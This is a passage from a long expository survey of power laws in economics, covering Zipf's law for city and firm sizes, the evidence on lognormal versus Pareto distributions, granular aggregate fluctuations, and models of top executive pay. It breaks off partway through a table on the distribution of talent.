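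Productivity shocks can play the same role as amenity shocks. Gabaix's 2016 survey cites Rossi-Hansberg and Wright (2007) as an example of later work that adds more economics to random growth. In their model, productivity shocks hit whole industries, and cities grow, shrink, appear or disappear as work shifts among them. The model yields Zipf's law under two extreme sets of assumptions.

Constant returns are a strange assumption for cities, since many economists think cities exist because people are more productive when they live close together. In the same survey, Gabaix suggests that the advantages and drawbacks of size may be small, or other large factors, such as urban amenities or geography, may partly offset them. If the gains were large and nothing offset them, big cities would grow faster than small ones, and Gibrat's law would fail.

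### Talented people in large cities

In *Productive Cities* (2014), Behrens, Duranton and Robert-Nicoud offer a static explanation, in which a city's size depends on who lives there now rather than on past shocks. Talented people gain more from large cities, so they choose to live in them, and small differences in talent produce large differences in city size.

A stripped-down version shows how this works. Let a person of talent t in a city of L people earn t · L^a and pay c · L^b in rent and commuting costs. Both rise with city size, but costs rise faster, so b is greater than a. The city size that leaves such a person best off is proportional to

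t^(1/(b − a)).

If a is 0.05 and b is 0.07, the power is 50. A person with 1% more talent then prefers a city 64% larger. The benefits and costs of size nearly cancel, so a slight change in the benefits changes the best size a lot.

Zipf's law then follows from counting the cities at each level of talent. Suppose that each small step up in talent contains about the same number of people, say ten million. They fill a hundred cities at the level where cities have 100,000 residents, but only ten where cities have a million. The number of cities is therefore inversely proportional to their size, as under Zipf's law. The result does not require equal numbers of people at every level, because the relevant range of talent is narrow. If city size rises with the 50th power of talent, cities that differ a hundredfold in size differ by only about 10% in their residents' talent. Even if talent followed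 a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, the exponent for cities would be 1 + 3/50, or 1.06.

Differences among people therefore produce the heavy tail that luck produces in the random-growth model. The weak point is the power of 50, which depends on b − a being only 0.02. If b − a were 0.2, the power would be 5 and, with the same distribution of talent, ζ would be 1.6. Gabaix's 2009 review rules out explanations that depend on such a fine balance between parameters. The rise and fall in the benefits of city size may really be that closely matched, but the theory requires this in many countries and periods.

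The sorting account can explain why larger cities tend to be richer per head, which the simple random-growth model leaves out. Cottineau notes that total income usually rises more than proportionally with a city's population. This would happen if talented people gathered in large cities, but also if large cities made everyone more productive. Data on the same people before and after a move could help separate the two explanations.

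### The dispute over small places

Gabaix's theory concerns the upper tail, and for a long time most studies covered only large cities. In 2004 the economist Jan Eeckhout examined all 25,359 places in the American census, down to the smallest villages. Their sizes fitted a lognormal distribution, with the logarithm of size having a mean of 7.28 and a standard deviation of 1.75. Eeckhout took this as evidence of pure Gibrat's law, with no floor on size and with local productivity shocks moving people between places.

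Levy (2009), in *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities*, replied that the lognormal does not fit the largest 0.6% of places. These roughly 150 places hold more than 23% of the population, and their sizes follow a power law with an exponent that Levy estimated at 1.35. Levy concluded that simple proportional growth could not have produced the whole distribution.

Eeckhout's reply, also titled *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities* (2009), argued that the largest cities looked far from the fitted curve because of how they were plotted. Eeckhout's test allows the observed and fitted cumulative shares to differ by up to 0.0056, or 142 ranks out of 25,359, and the largest cities were within that band. A rank–size plot on logarithmic axes stretches out the few largest cities and compresses the thousands of small ones. A difference of 142 ranks is invisible on the plot at rank 10,000 but takes up nearly half of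 the vertical axis at rank 1.

That defence is weaker than it sounds, because the margin of 142 ranks is almost as large as the group in dispute, the roughly 150 places with more than 160,000 people. Eeckhout's lognormal implies only about 90 such places. The shortfall of 60 is two-fifths of the group, yet it falls within the margin. The lognormal also gives only about a one in a hundred chance that any city would be as large as New York.

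Eeckhout also argued that the tail of a lognormal with a large standard deviation is almost indistinguishable from a power law. But the standard deviation here is 1.75, which is not large enough for that. The lognormal's local exponent rises from about 1.5 at 160,000 people to 2.8 at New York's eight million, while the exponent of Levy's power law stays at 1.35.

Two of Eeckhout's other objections are stronger. First, Levy compared a power law fitted to the largest places with a lognormal fitted to all places, and a curve fitted to part of the data will nearly always fit that part better. Second, choosing the cutoff after looking at the plot favours whichever conclusion the researcher has in mind. When Clauset and colleagues fitted both distributions to the same group of large places, neither fitted clearly better. Levy is probably right that one lognormal cannot describe both villages and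 large cities, but the large cities alone do not establish a power law.

The answer matters for the theory because random growth can produce a lognormal without a floor on city size. But that distribution keeps widening, so it can describe city sizes only at one moment. If the variance of log size rose by 0.1 per decade, cities that began equal would take about three centuries to reach a standard deviation of 1.75 in log size. That is not absurd for the United States, but much older urban systems should then be far more unequal, unless their cities grow more steadily.

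The places in this dispute are official units, and one large urban area may contain dozens of them. Rozenfeld and colleagues (2011) instead built cities from detailed population maps by joining populated areas that lie close together. *A worldwide model for boundaries of urban settlements* uses a later version of this method with a critical distance of 3 km. Gabaix reports that the resulting clusters in the United Kingdom follow a fairly straight line from about 500 inhabitants upwards, and that above 12,000 the exponent is statistically indistinguishable from 1. This evidence suggests that the power law reaches much further down than Levy's top 0.6%, and that some of the lognormal's curvature may come from the official boundaries. But Soo's average exponent for agglomerations is 0.87, so a more careful definition doesn't always bring the exponent closer to 1.

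### Does growth depend on size?

Tests of Gibrat's law have given mixed results. Soo describes two studies of similar American data, in which Black and Henderson rejected the law while Ioannides and Overman, using a different method, accepted it. *New Evidence on Gibrat's Law for Cities* followed all cities in the United States, Spain and Italy through the twentieth century. The law tended to hold for the largest cities but not exactly for the full range of sizes, because size generally affected the variance of growth.

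Gabaix's 1999 paper works out what such departures would do to the distribution. Let g(S) be the average growth rate of relative size among cities of size S, and v²(S) its variance. The exponent near size S is then

ζ(S) = 1 − 2g(S)/v²(S) + (elasticity of v² with respect to S).

Under Gibrat's law and with a very low floor, g is zero and v² is constant, so ζ = 1. If smaller cities have more variable growth, the last term is negative for them. For example, if the variance falls by 13% with each doubling of size, its elasticity is −0.2 and the local exponent is 0.8. Gabaix uses this to explain why the United States has fewer cities below 100,000 people than Zipf's law predicts from the large ones.

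A plausible explanation is that shocks to different industries partly cancel out in a larger city, while a town with one factory depends on a single industry. But bad government or a regional recession affects a whole city, whatever its size. Above a certain size, these citywide shocks account for most of the variance, so it stops falling.

The term for average growth is more troubling because tiny differences in growth change the exponent so much. If the variance is 0.01 a year, or 0.1 per decade, and cities of some size grow just 0.1 percentage points a year faster than average, their local exponent drops from 1 to 0.8. Researchers could hardly detect such a difference. With 135 cities followed for fifty years, a comparison between the larger and smaller halves would have a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points a year, even if each year's growth were independent of the last. A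 study that finds no effect of size on growth therefore supports Gibrat's law too roughly to predict an exponent of 1.

*Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (2025) finds that large cities grow faster than small ones early in a country's urbanization, but that this advantage later fades. Under Gabaix's formula, the early advantage would lower the exponent, making city sizes more unequal. Cottineau's estimates do show more unequal city sizes in countries where at most 20% of people live in cities than in countries where 20% to 60% do. However, inequality appears to rise again above 60%, which a fading advantage would not explain.

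It may also matter which cities a researcher groups together. *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* cites work by Cristelli, Batty and Pietronero, who found that the rank–size pattern depends on the size of the data set and on whether it is coherent. Gabaix's account of random growth does not require a coherent set of cities, because merging regions that each follow Zipf's law produces a distribution that also follows it.

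The most direct evidence against pure random growth is that Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War largely returned to their previous sizes, as Davis and Weinstein found in a 2002 study that Gabaix cites. Under Gibrat's law, they would have had no tendency to recover, because a city's growth does not depend on its size. Their locations, or their former residents' ties to them, evidently had lasting value. If most cities have a natural size to which they return, the power law must come from whatever determines those sizes. Krugman suggested in 1996 that natural advantages such as harbours might follow a power law, but that does not explain why the exponent for cities is so close to 1.

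## Firm sizes and sales: how choices magnify differences in ability

People's choices hardly affect the exponent in the simple model of city growth, but several economists have argued that choices strongly affect the distribution of firm sizes. Managers decide how many people to hire and buyers decide whose products to buy, and these decisions could turn modest differences in ability into enormous differences in size.

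The standard figures come from *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (Axtell, 2001), which used tax and census records on all American firms. In 1997, about 5.5 million firms had employees, with a mean of 19 and a median of three. Axtell sorted these firms into bins, each three times as wide as the one before, and plotted the density of firms against their size on logarithmic axes. The points fell close to a straight line with a slope of −2.059 and a standard error of 0.054. A Pareto density falls as 1/x^(ζ+1), so the exponent ζ is 1.059, close to the value of 1 in Zipf's law. Measuring size by receipts instead of employees gave an exponent of 0.994. The pattern also held when Axtell added 15.4 million businesses with no employees, most of them self-employed people, although the smallest and largest firms were rarer than the line implied.

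Gabaix points out that most static theories of the firm, such as those based on fixed costs or economies of scope, would not predict Zipf's law. They imply a best size for each firm, but don't explain why those sizes should follow a power law. A static theory can still produce a power law if it assumes that ability follows one, or if size rises steeply enough as ability approaches some limit.

### Talented managers hire more people

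Robert Lucas proposed in 1978 that managers' limited attention limits the size of firms. In a simple version of the model, a manager of talent x with n workers produces

x · n^α,

where α lies between 0 and 1. Each additional worker adds less than the one before, because the manager has less attention to give to each of them. Every worker costs the same wage w, so the manager chooses n to maximise x · n^α − wn. Setting the derivative to zero gives αx · n^(α−1) = w, and solving for n gives

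n = (αx/w)^(1/(1−α)).

Firm size is therefore proportional to talent raised to the power 1/(1 − α). This power is large when α is close to 1, because extra workers are then almost as productive as the first few, so a slight advantage in talent justifies hiring many more. With α = 0.8, the power is 5. A manager with 10% more talent hires 61% more workers, and one with twice the talent hires 32 times as many.

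If talent is Pareto with exponent ζ_x, the transfer rule makes firm size Pareto with exponent ζ_x(1 − α). With an exponent of 5, talent is only mildly unequal, and the top 1% of managers have 2.5% of all talent. If α = 0.8, firm size then has an exponent of 1, which is Zipf's law.

These differences in talent do not affect output per worker, x · n^(α−1), because the hiring rule makes it equal to w/α in every firm. A talented manager keeps hiring until the last worker adds no more than the last worker does at other firms, so talent affects only the size of the firm.

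The model assumes the power law in talent, and nothing in it brings the exponent for firms close to 1. With the same talent and an α of 0.75, the exponent would be 1.25. With an α of 0.85, it would be 0.75. The average is finite only if the exponent is above 1, so in the second case average demand for workers per firm would be infinite, and no wage could balance supply and demand. Matching Axtell's 1.059 would require a talent exponent of 5.3. Gabaix rejects explanations of city sizes that depend on this kind of fine balance between parameters.

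The model also fits small firms badly. In Lucas's account, people choose between running a firm and working for a wage. A manager who employs n workers at wage w makes a profit of wn(1 − α)/α, which equals the wage when n is α/(1 − α). With α = 0.8, that is four workers, so nobody would run a smaller firm, yet half of American firms have three or fewer workers.

### Productive firms attract more buyers

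Trade economists use a similar model in which buyers make the choices. In Marc Melitz's 2003 model, each firm sells its own variety of a product. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between varieties. When a firm cuts its price by 1%, it sells about σ% more units. Demand for a firm's variety is A · p^(−σ), where p is its price and A depends on buyers' total spending and on rivals' prices.

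Suppose that a worker in the firm makes φ units, so that φ is the firm's productivity and each unit costs w/φ. The most profitable price is a fixed multiple of this cost, σ/(σ − 1) times w/φ. Revenue is price times quantity, or A · p^(1−σ), so

revenue ∝ φ^(σ−1).

Thomas Chaney's 2008 version adds the assumption that productivity is Pareto with exponent k, which makes revenue Pareto with exponent k/(σ − 1). The number of workers a firm needs to make its output is also proportional to φ^(σ−1), so employment has the same exponent as revenue.

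With σ = 5 and k = 4.2, a firm that is 10% more productive than a rival charges 9% less, sells 61% more units and earns 46% more revenue. The exponent falls from 4.2 for productivity to 1.05 for sales, so the top 1% of firms have 3% of total productivity but 80% of sales. If buyers were a little less willing to switch, with σ = 4, the exponent for sales would be 1.4 and the top 1% would have 27% of sales. Buyers' behaviour thus accounts for most of the concentration in this model, although the power law itself comes from the assumption about productivity.

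This is mathematically the same as Lucas's model. A firm has to lower its price to sell more, so its revenue rises less than proportionally with its workforce, just as output does in Lucas's model because a manager's attention is limited. Lucas's α corresponds to (σ − 1)/σ, so a σ of 5 gives an α of 0.8. Melitz also gives every firm a fixed cost, which forces the least productive firms to close. This removes the bottom of the distribution but leaves the exponent unchanged, because the part of a Pareto distribution above any cutoff is Pareto with the same exponent.

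The result depends on how demand responds to price. Mrázová, Neary and Parenti worked out in *Sales and Markup Dispersion* which demand functions give sales the same kind of distribution as productivity. A firm expands until its marginal revenue, the revenue from one more unit, equals the cost of that unit, w/φ. Revenue is therefore a power of productivity exactly when marginal revenue is a power of revenue, meaning that a 1% rise in revenue always lowers marginal revenue by a fixed percentage. Demand with a constant σ meets this condition, and so do some demand functions in which buyers' sensitivity to price changes with the amount sold.

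Many familiar demand functions don't meet it. Suppose price falls linearly with quantity, p = a − bq. A firm with unit cost c then earns revenue of (a² − c²)/4b, which stays below a²/4b however productive the firm becomes, so sales would have no heavy tail even if productivity followed a power law.

Productivity may not follow a power law. *Welfare and Trade without Pareto* (Head, Mayer and Thoenig, 2014) replaces the Pareto distribution with a lognormal. When σ is constant, log revenue is a constant plus σ − 1 times log productivity, so lognormal productivity produces lognormal sales with a log standard deviation σ − 1 times as large. Buyers' choices still magnify the differences between firms, but they cannot turn a lognormal into a power law. The distribution also matters for trade policy, because a standard formula for the gains from trade relies on a 1% fall in trade costs raising trade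 by the same percentage between any two countries. This holds with Pareto productivity, but with lognormal productivity the percentage varies from one pair of countries to another.

The direct evidence favours the lognormal. In *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018) examined productivity estimates for a little over half of American manufacturing establishments (single sites such as factories) and found that a lognormal fitted them far better than a Pareto distribution. They also cite research by Combes and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion for French firms.

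The standard deviation was about 0.56 for log productivity and 1.76 for the log number of employees. If establishments differed only in productivity, a σ of about 4.1 would account for the gap. This calculation is rough because the productivity estimates are based on revenue and so mix productivity with prices. In Melitz's model, more productive firms charge proportionally lower prices, so revenue per worker, leaving fixed costs aside, would be the same at every firm and would not reveal the productivity differences that the model relies on.

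Exports provide another test of Zipf's law. If only firms above some size export, an exponent near 1 implies that the average exporter is vastly larger than other firms. Kondo and colleagues report that Armenter and Koren needed an exponent of about 1.65, far from Zipf's law, to match the actual difference in size. Either firm sizes don't follow a Pareto distribution or size alone doesn't determine which firms export.

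### A heavy tail from ordinary differences in skill

Lucas called his own description of management "a shallow one" because it left out what managers do. *A Theory of Pareto Distributions* (Geerolf, 2017) starts from a model by Luis Garicano in which production consists of solving problems, and managers deal with the ones their workers cannot solve. In this setting, a power law in firm size can arise even if skill has a narrow range and no heavy tail.

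Each person has one unit of time and a skill between 1 − Δ and 1, which is the share of problems that the person can solve. A worker with skill x spends the unit of time on one unit of problems and fails to solve a share 1 − x of them. A manager needs h units of time to deal with each unit of unsolved problems, where h is less than 1. The worker therefore takes up h(1 − x) of the manager's time, and the manager can supervise

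n = 1/(h(1 − x))

workers of this kind. Economists call n the manager's span of control.

Suppose h is 0.5. A manager can then supervise 200 workers who each solve 99% of their problems, or 2,000 workers who each solve 99.9%. The better workers would produce less than 1% more if they worked alone, but a manager can supervise ten times as many of them.

The most skilled people become managers, because a manager's skill applies to the problems of many workers. The best managers also work with the best workers, because better workers allow a larger team, and extra skill in the manager is worth more when the team is larger. A manager of skill y with workers of skill x produces y/(h(1 − x)).

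The exponent follows from matching the supply of managers' time to the demand for it. Let u₁ be the failure rate of a worker, 1 − x, and u₂ the failure rate of that worker's manager. Suppose first that skills are evenly distributed and that their range is narrow, so that managers are a small part of the population. The managers with failure rates below u₂ supply an amount of time proportional to u₂. They supervise the workers with failure rates below u₁, who between them need time proportional to the sum of h · u from u = 0 to u₁, which is h · u₁²/2. Supply equals demand when

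u₂ = h · u₁²/2.

Since n = 1/(h · u₁), the span of control can also be written in terms of the manager's own failure rate:

n = 1/√(2h · u₂).

A manager has more than N workers if u₂ is below 1/(2hN²). Failure rates are evenly distributed, so the chance of this is proportional to 1/N². The span of control is therefore Pareto with exponent 2, up to some maximum.

Geerolf proves that the upper tail has an exponent of 2 whenever the density of skill is continuous and above zero at the highest skill level, so skill need not be evenly distributed. The largest teams belong to managers whose failure rates are close to zero, and almost any smooth distribution is nearly flat over such a small range.

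Narrowing the range of skill makes firm sizes more unequal. If h is 0.7 and skills run from 70% to 100%, teams have between 5 and 46 workers. If skills run only from 98% to 100%, teams have between 71 and about 10,200. The largest team is then 143 times the size of the smallest, up from about ten times. Geerolf concludes that a perfect Pareto distribution would indicate that people have nearly identical skills, and that departures from it contain the information about differences in skill. An economy whose smallest firm has 71 workers is unrealistic, so the theory describes only the upper tail.

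Adding layers of management lowers the exponent. In a firm with three layers, middle managers pass the problems that they cannot solve to a top manager with failure rate u₃. Workers have already solved the easier problems, so a middle manager fails on a share u₂/u₁ of those that remain. Since u₁ is proportional to √u₂, this share is also proportional to √u₂. Adding up the time that it requires of top managers gives

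u₃ ∝ u₂^(3/2).

A top manager can supervise a number of middle managers proportional to u₁/u₂, each of whom has a number of workers proportional to 1/u₁. The firm's total workforce is therefore proportional to 1/u₂, or to u₃^(−2/3), and its exponent is 3/2. Repeating the argument for L layers gives

ζ = 1 + 1/(L − 1).

The exponent falls because good managers are matched with good subordinates, so the top managers with the most middle managers also get the ones whose teams are largest. If the number of middle managers and the size of their teams were independent, each with an exponent of 2, their product would still have an exponent of 2.

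| Layers | Pareto exponent ζ | Share of the largest 1% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 32% |
| 6 | 1.2 | 46% |
| 18 | 1.06 | 77% |

The exponent approaches Zipf's value of 1 slowly as the number of layers grows. Geerolf calculates that an economy of a million people would have six layers, which implies an exponent of 1.2. Axtell's estimate would require about 18 layers, far more than most companies have.

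The theory's clearest prediction is an exponent of 2 for a single layer of management, whatever the distribution of skill. Geerolf tested it on French records from 2007, which initially contained 56 million matches between workers and employers. The records group employees into senior staff, supervisors, clerical workers and manual workers. Geerolf approximated team size in each establishment by dividing the number of employees in one category by the number in the category above. The exponent in the upper tail was 1.96. This is impressively close to the value the theory fixes in advance, although the ratio of two job categories only approximates who reports to whom.

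The number of establishments per firm had an exponent of 1.33. Geerolf infers from this that two levels of management lie between a chief executive and the head of each establishment. This is weaker evidence, because Geerolf did not count the levels independently.

The theory also predicts that firms are more unequal in size than their establishments. Slides by Geerolf (2025), also titled *A Theory of Pareto Distributions*, give exponents of 1.01 for American firms and 1.33 for establishments. But other explanations are possible. Cao, Hyatt, Mukoyama and colleagues (2022), in *Firm Growth through New Establishments*, find heavy tails both in the number of establishments per firm and in the number of workers per establishment. Average firm size rose between 1990 and 2014, mainly because firms, especially very large ones, opened more establishments. Their model reproduces all these tails without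 any role for layers of management. Instead, innovation leads firms to expand existing establishments or open new ones.

The main reason to doubt Geerolf's theory is its assumption about perfect skill. The range of skill can be narrow, but the power law requires it to include some people who can solve every problem and workers who come arbitrarily close to that. If even the best workers failed on 1% of problems, no manager could directly supervise more than 100/h of them, and each layer's tail would stop there.

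### Growth and the age of large firms

Random growth is the main alternative to these static models. In Erzo Luttmer's 2007 model, shocks to productivity make firms grow or shrink by random percentages. Firms close if they cannot cover a fixed cost, and new firms enter by imitating existing ones. The exponent is close to 1 when entry is expensive or imitation is difficult. Differences in productivity come from past luck in this model, whereas Lucas and Chaney take them as given.

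Random growth explains the exponent without fine tuning. With a minimum size of one employee and an average of 19, the formula for cities with a floor gives 1/(1 − 1/19), or 1.056. Axtell used a version that allows for a limited number of firms and obtained 0.997. Both figures are close to the estimate of 1.059, which supports the theory, but the formulas assume an exact power law down to one employee, and the data do not follow one.

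The ages of large firms are harder to explain. If firms become large through many years of moderately good luck, the largest should mostly be old. In *Explaining Zipf's Law by Rapid Growth*, Arata, Yoshikawa and Okamoto (2025) checked this with sales data on more than a million Japanese firms and found that the share of younger firms stayed the same or even rose with size. The sales of firms younger than 50 years had a Pareto tail, even within five-year age groups. Among firms older than 70, the distribution was closer to a lognormal.

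Arata and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distribution of growth rates, which has a heavier tail than most models assume. Large growth over several years usually comes from many fairly good years when the tail is light, but from one extraordinary year when the tail is heavy enough. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance that n years of growth add up to more than some large amount is roughly n times the chance that a single year exceeds it. Consistent with this, when they set aside the best year of each of the firms that had grown most, the remaining years looked like those of ordinary firms.

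This evidence counts against slow accumulation and against the idea that some firms have a lasting advantage in growth. It does not count against the models of Lucas and Melitz, because in those models a firm whose productivity suddenly improved would immediately choose to be much larger, and that would look like a jump. Geerolf cites Cabral and Mata's finding that the sizes of Portuguese firms were already very unequal at birth, which also suggests that early differences matter. But jumps do not explain the exponent. In the account of Arata and colleagues, it depends on the tail of growth rates and on the sizes at which firms start, which they measure rather than derive.

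Connecting firms with each other can also speed up random growth. In Axtell and Guerrero's model, from *On the Emergence of Zipfian Size Distributions*, one firm gains a worker only when another loses one. They prove that if workers tend to move towards larger firms, the exponent approaches 1. Workers' choices then cause the power law, although the model needs a separate reason for them to prefer large employers, such as higher pay.

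### Heavy tails without Zipf's law

All these theories are meant to explain an exponent near 1, but Zipf's law may describe firms less well than Axtell's plot suggests. Kondo and colleagues used confidential census records on nearly every private American firm outside farming. When they repeated Axtell's regression, they got a slope of −2.057, almost the same as Axtell's. But when they estimated the exponent by maximum likelihood, which counts every firm equally, they found 0.61 for all firms in 1997.

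The two methods give such different results because they weight small firms differently. Axtell's regression has only thirteen points, one for each bin, so the bin with the largest firms counts as much as the bin with the smallest, which contains a large share of all firms. Small firms dominate the maximum likelihood estimate, and they don't follow a power law.

Raising the cutoff brings the two methods closer together. The estimate is 0.97 among firms with at least 5 employees, 1.12 with at least 50, 1.01 with at least 500, and 1.23 with at least 10,000. The last group has about 800 firms, so its estimate has a standard error of only about 0.04. Kondo and colleagues conclude that the distribution is not Pareto, because a true Pareto exponent would be the same at every cutoff. A reader who follows the advice to "estimate, don't test" might be more struck by how little the exponent changes,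 since it stays between 0.97 and 1.12 for all cutoffs from 5 to 5,000 employees.

Kondo and colleagues also compared the Pareto distribution with a lognormal at each cutoff. The lognormal fitted better with cutoffs up to 10 employees and from 400 upwards, while the Pareto fitted better between 25 and 200. However, the lognormal fitted to firms with at least 500 employees is very different from the one that fits the whole population. Its log size has a mean of −21.3 and a standard deviation of 5.4, so if it described all firms, the median firm would have less than a billionth of an employee. Among large firms it is close to a power law, with a local exponent that rises only from 0.94 at 500 employees to 1.10 at 50,000.

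Comparing actual firms with simulated ones shows the failures of the simple distributions more clearly. The last column is for the distribution Kondo and colleagues prefer, in which size is the product of a Pareto and a lognormal variable.

| American firms in 1997 | Actual | Pareto, ζ = 1.06 | Lognormal | Pareto × lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms with 1–4 employees | 54.8% | 81.9% | 54.9% | 55.8% |
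| Share of jobs in firms with 1–4 employees | 5.7% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Share of jobs in firms with 10,000 or more | 24.7% | 36.6% | 0.2% | 15.6% |

The Pareto distribution predicts far too many tiny firms. The lognormal fits small firms almost perfectly but predicts almost none of the largest firms, which employ a quarter of all workers. Multiplying a Pareto variable by a lognormal one gives a distribution that fits both small and large firms much better. Its upper tail has the Pareto part's exponent, 1.25, because the lognormal part has a thinner tail. When Kondo and colleagues applied Axtell's method, a regression on a few bins, to artificial firms drawn from this distribution, they got an average exponent of 1.12. The method can therefore give a result close to Zipf's law when the true tail is thinner.

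The published version, *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (Kondo, Lewis and Stella, 2023), keeps the main conclusion, including for firms far into the upper tail. *Where Gibrat meets Zipf* (Bee, Riccaboni and Schiavo, 2017) found a similar result outside the United States, rejecting the Pareto distribution for the population of French firms as a whole.

The product distribution can be interpreted naturally using Melitz's model, where a firm's sales depend on its productivity and on how much buyers like what it makes. If productivity is lognormal and appeal to buyers is Pareto, sales follow the product distribution. This would fit the evidence on factory productivity, but it moves the unexplained power law from productivity to demand. William Reed showed in 2001 that random growth can also produce this distribution, so its good fit does not settle whether ability or luck is responsible.

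In manufacturing, the exponent of the Pareto part was 2.89 for establishments (individual sites) in 2012 but 1.15 for firms. Individual sites have a fairly thin tail, so the extreme inequality among manufacturers must come mainly from some firms owning many sites. A complete theory would have to explain why some firms can repeat their success at many sites, but Lucas's and Melitz's models do not distinguish between a firm and its sites.

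### How single firms can move the economy

The thickness of the tail affects how stable a whole economy is. Suppose that each firm's output varies by 12% a year for reasons of its own, such as a failed product or a strike. If an economy has a million firms of equal size, good and bad luck nearly cancel, and total output varies by only 12%/√1,000,000, or 0.012%. When firms differ in size, the calculation uses each firm's share of the total, s_i:

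variation of total output = 12% × √(Σ s_i²).

If a million firms follow Zipf's law exactly, the largest has 7% of the total, and the formula gives about 1.1%. This is about 90 times the result for firms of equal size, and large enough to matter for the business cycle. Gabaix made this argument in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011), and economists now call an economy "granular" if its largest firms are big enough to move the total.

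The exponent, ζ, determines how quickly the variation shrinks as the number of firms, N, grows. Kondo and colleagues show that the variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if ζ is above 2, to 1/N^(1−1/ζ) if ζ is between 1 and 2, and to 1/ln N under Zipf's law, where ζ is 1. If ζ is below 1, the variation does not shrink, because a few firms dominate however many others there are. A millionfold increase in N would divide the variation by 1,000 if ζ were above 2, but only by about 16 if ζ were 1.25. If firm sizes are lognormal, the variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as it does when all firms are the same size.

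Large firms can matter more than these rates suggest for a lognormal distribution, because the formula depends only on firms' actual shares, which are much more concentrated than in the lognormal fitted to all firms. In 1997 about 800 firms had a quarter of all jobs. If these 800 had been the same size, their shocks alone would have produced a variation of about 0.1%, four times what the fitted lognormal implies for the whole economy. The true figure must be higher because the firms were very unequal in size.

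Gabaix also estimated the effect using data on the 100 largest American firms. He measured each firm's own shock as the growth of its sales per worker minus the average growth among large firms, and weighted the shocks by the firms' sales relative to GDP. The combined shocks accounted for about a third of the fluctuations in American output growth. This estimate depends on how well subtracting the average removes causes that several large firms share. If oil prices or defence spending affect a few large firms in the same way, part of an industry's shock will be counted as shocks to individual firms.

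The calculation also assumes that large firms are as volatile as small ones. A working paper from the U.S. Census Bureau finds that they are less volatile, which substantially reduces the effect of firm-specific shocks on the economy. The paper attributes this to market power. Estimates for American manufacturers indicate that buyers respond less to large firms' prices, so a change in productivity affects a large firm's sales less than a small firm's. If so, σ is not the same for all firms, and buyers' choices magnify productivity differences among the largest firms less than Melitz and Chaney assumed.

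## Top pay: matching the best to the biggest, and fortunes that compound

A manager who makes slightly better decisions is worth more to a large firm than to a small one. Differences in firm size can therefore make pay very unequal, even among managers who are almost equally good. Some theories of top pay combine this idea with competition for talent. Others rely on growth over time, since an income that grows by some percentage every year becomes very large if the growth lasts. The two kinds of theory differ on how quickly inequality can rise, so the increase in American top incomes since about 1980 can help test them.

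### Small differences in talent and large markets

The economist Sherwin Rosen published "The Economics of Superstars" in 1981 to explain why a few performers earn far more than others who are almost as good. Audiences want the best performance, and two mediocre ones don't make up for missing it. A performer can also serve a larger audience with little extra work, since making a recording takes the same effort whether a thousand people buy it or ten million.

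Suppose two pianists make recordings that cost nothing to copy, and every listener would pay 10 cents more for the better one. Competition from the weaker pianist limits the better pianist's advantage to 10 cents per listener. That advantage is worth $100 with 1,000 listeners and $1 million with ten million. The reward for talent is the gap in talent multiplied by the size of the market, so technology that enlarges the market raises the reward even if nobody's talent changes.

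Economists have questioned both steps of the argument. *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri 2012) finds that superstars can appear in markets without Rosen's special conditions, and that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler 2005) disputes the premise that stars are more talented. People enjoy an artist more if they know the artist's work and can discuss it with others, so someone who happens to be slightly better known at first can become a star without being any better. Such stars owe their position to accumulated luck, as common words do in Simon's model.

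### Matching managers to firms

In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Gabaix and Landier turned Rosen's argument, which does not determine how unequal pay should be, into a formula for the pay of chief executives. They rank firms from largest to smallest, with S(n) as the value of the firm of rank n, and managers from most to least talented. A manager of talent T adds C · T · S to the value of a firm of size S, where C measures how much management matters. The same talent therefore raises any firm's value by the same percentage, which is worth more dollars in a larger firm.

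Competition sends the best manager to the largest firm. A manager who raises a firm's value by 1% adds $100 million at a firm worth $10 billion and $10 million at one worth $1 billion. A manager who raises it by 0.9% adds $90 million at the larger firm and $9 million at the smaller. Together they add $109 million if the better manager runs the larger firm, but only $100 million if they swap. Hiring the better manager instead of the other is worth $10 million to the larger firm and $1 million to the smaller, so the larger firm can always outbid the smaller one.

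The same competition determines differences in pay. Each firm could try to hire the manager one rank above its own, and it will refrain only if the extra pay is at least as large as the extra value. Since neighbouring firms are nearly the same size, the gap in pay between neighbouring managers must be

gap in pay = C · S(n) · gap in talent.

The pay of manager n is the sum of all the pay gaps from the bottom of the ranking up to rank n. Calculating it requires the sizes of firms and the gaps in talent.

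Gabaix and Landier modeled firm sizes with a power law, S(n) = A/n^α, where α is 1/ζ. They measured size as the market value of debt plus equity for the 500 largest American firms in each year from 1978 to 2004. The estimates of α averaged 1.10 with the Hill estimator and 0.87 with the corrected regression, so they set α to 1, which is Zipf's law.

Nobody can observe the distribution of managers' talent directly, so Gabaix and Landier use extreme value theory, the branch of probability that studies the largest values in big samples. The top of almost any standard distribution takes one of a few simple forms, whatever the rest looks like. Only the very top matters here, because the chief executives of the largest 1,000 firms come from a population of millions.

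Suppose, for example, that talent has a maximum, and that the number of people within a distance d of the maximum is proportional to d^(1/β). The manager of rank n is then at a distance proportional to n^β. The gap between neighbours is the rate at which this distance grows with rank, so it is proportional to

n^(β−1).

β depends on the distribution, but the gaps are always a power of rank. For distributions without a maximum, β is zero or negative, and the formula may need a correction that changes very slowly with rank.

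Multiplying this gap by firm size, A/n^α, makes the gap in pay proportional to n^(β−α−1). If α is greater than β, the sum of the gaps for managers near the top is

w(n) = [ABC/(α − β)] · n^(−(α−β)),

where w(n) is the pay of manager n and B sets the scale of the talent gaps. Pay is then a power law with exponent 1/(α − β). The table shows the results for different distributions of talent when firm sizes follow Zipf's law.

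| Talent near the top | β | Talent gap near rank 10, relative to rank 80 | Pay rises with | Pareto exponent of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly distributed up to a maximum | 1 | 1 | logarithm of firm size | no power law |
| Density falls to zero as the square root of the distance from the maximum | 2/3 | 2 | cube root of firm size | 3 |
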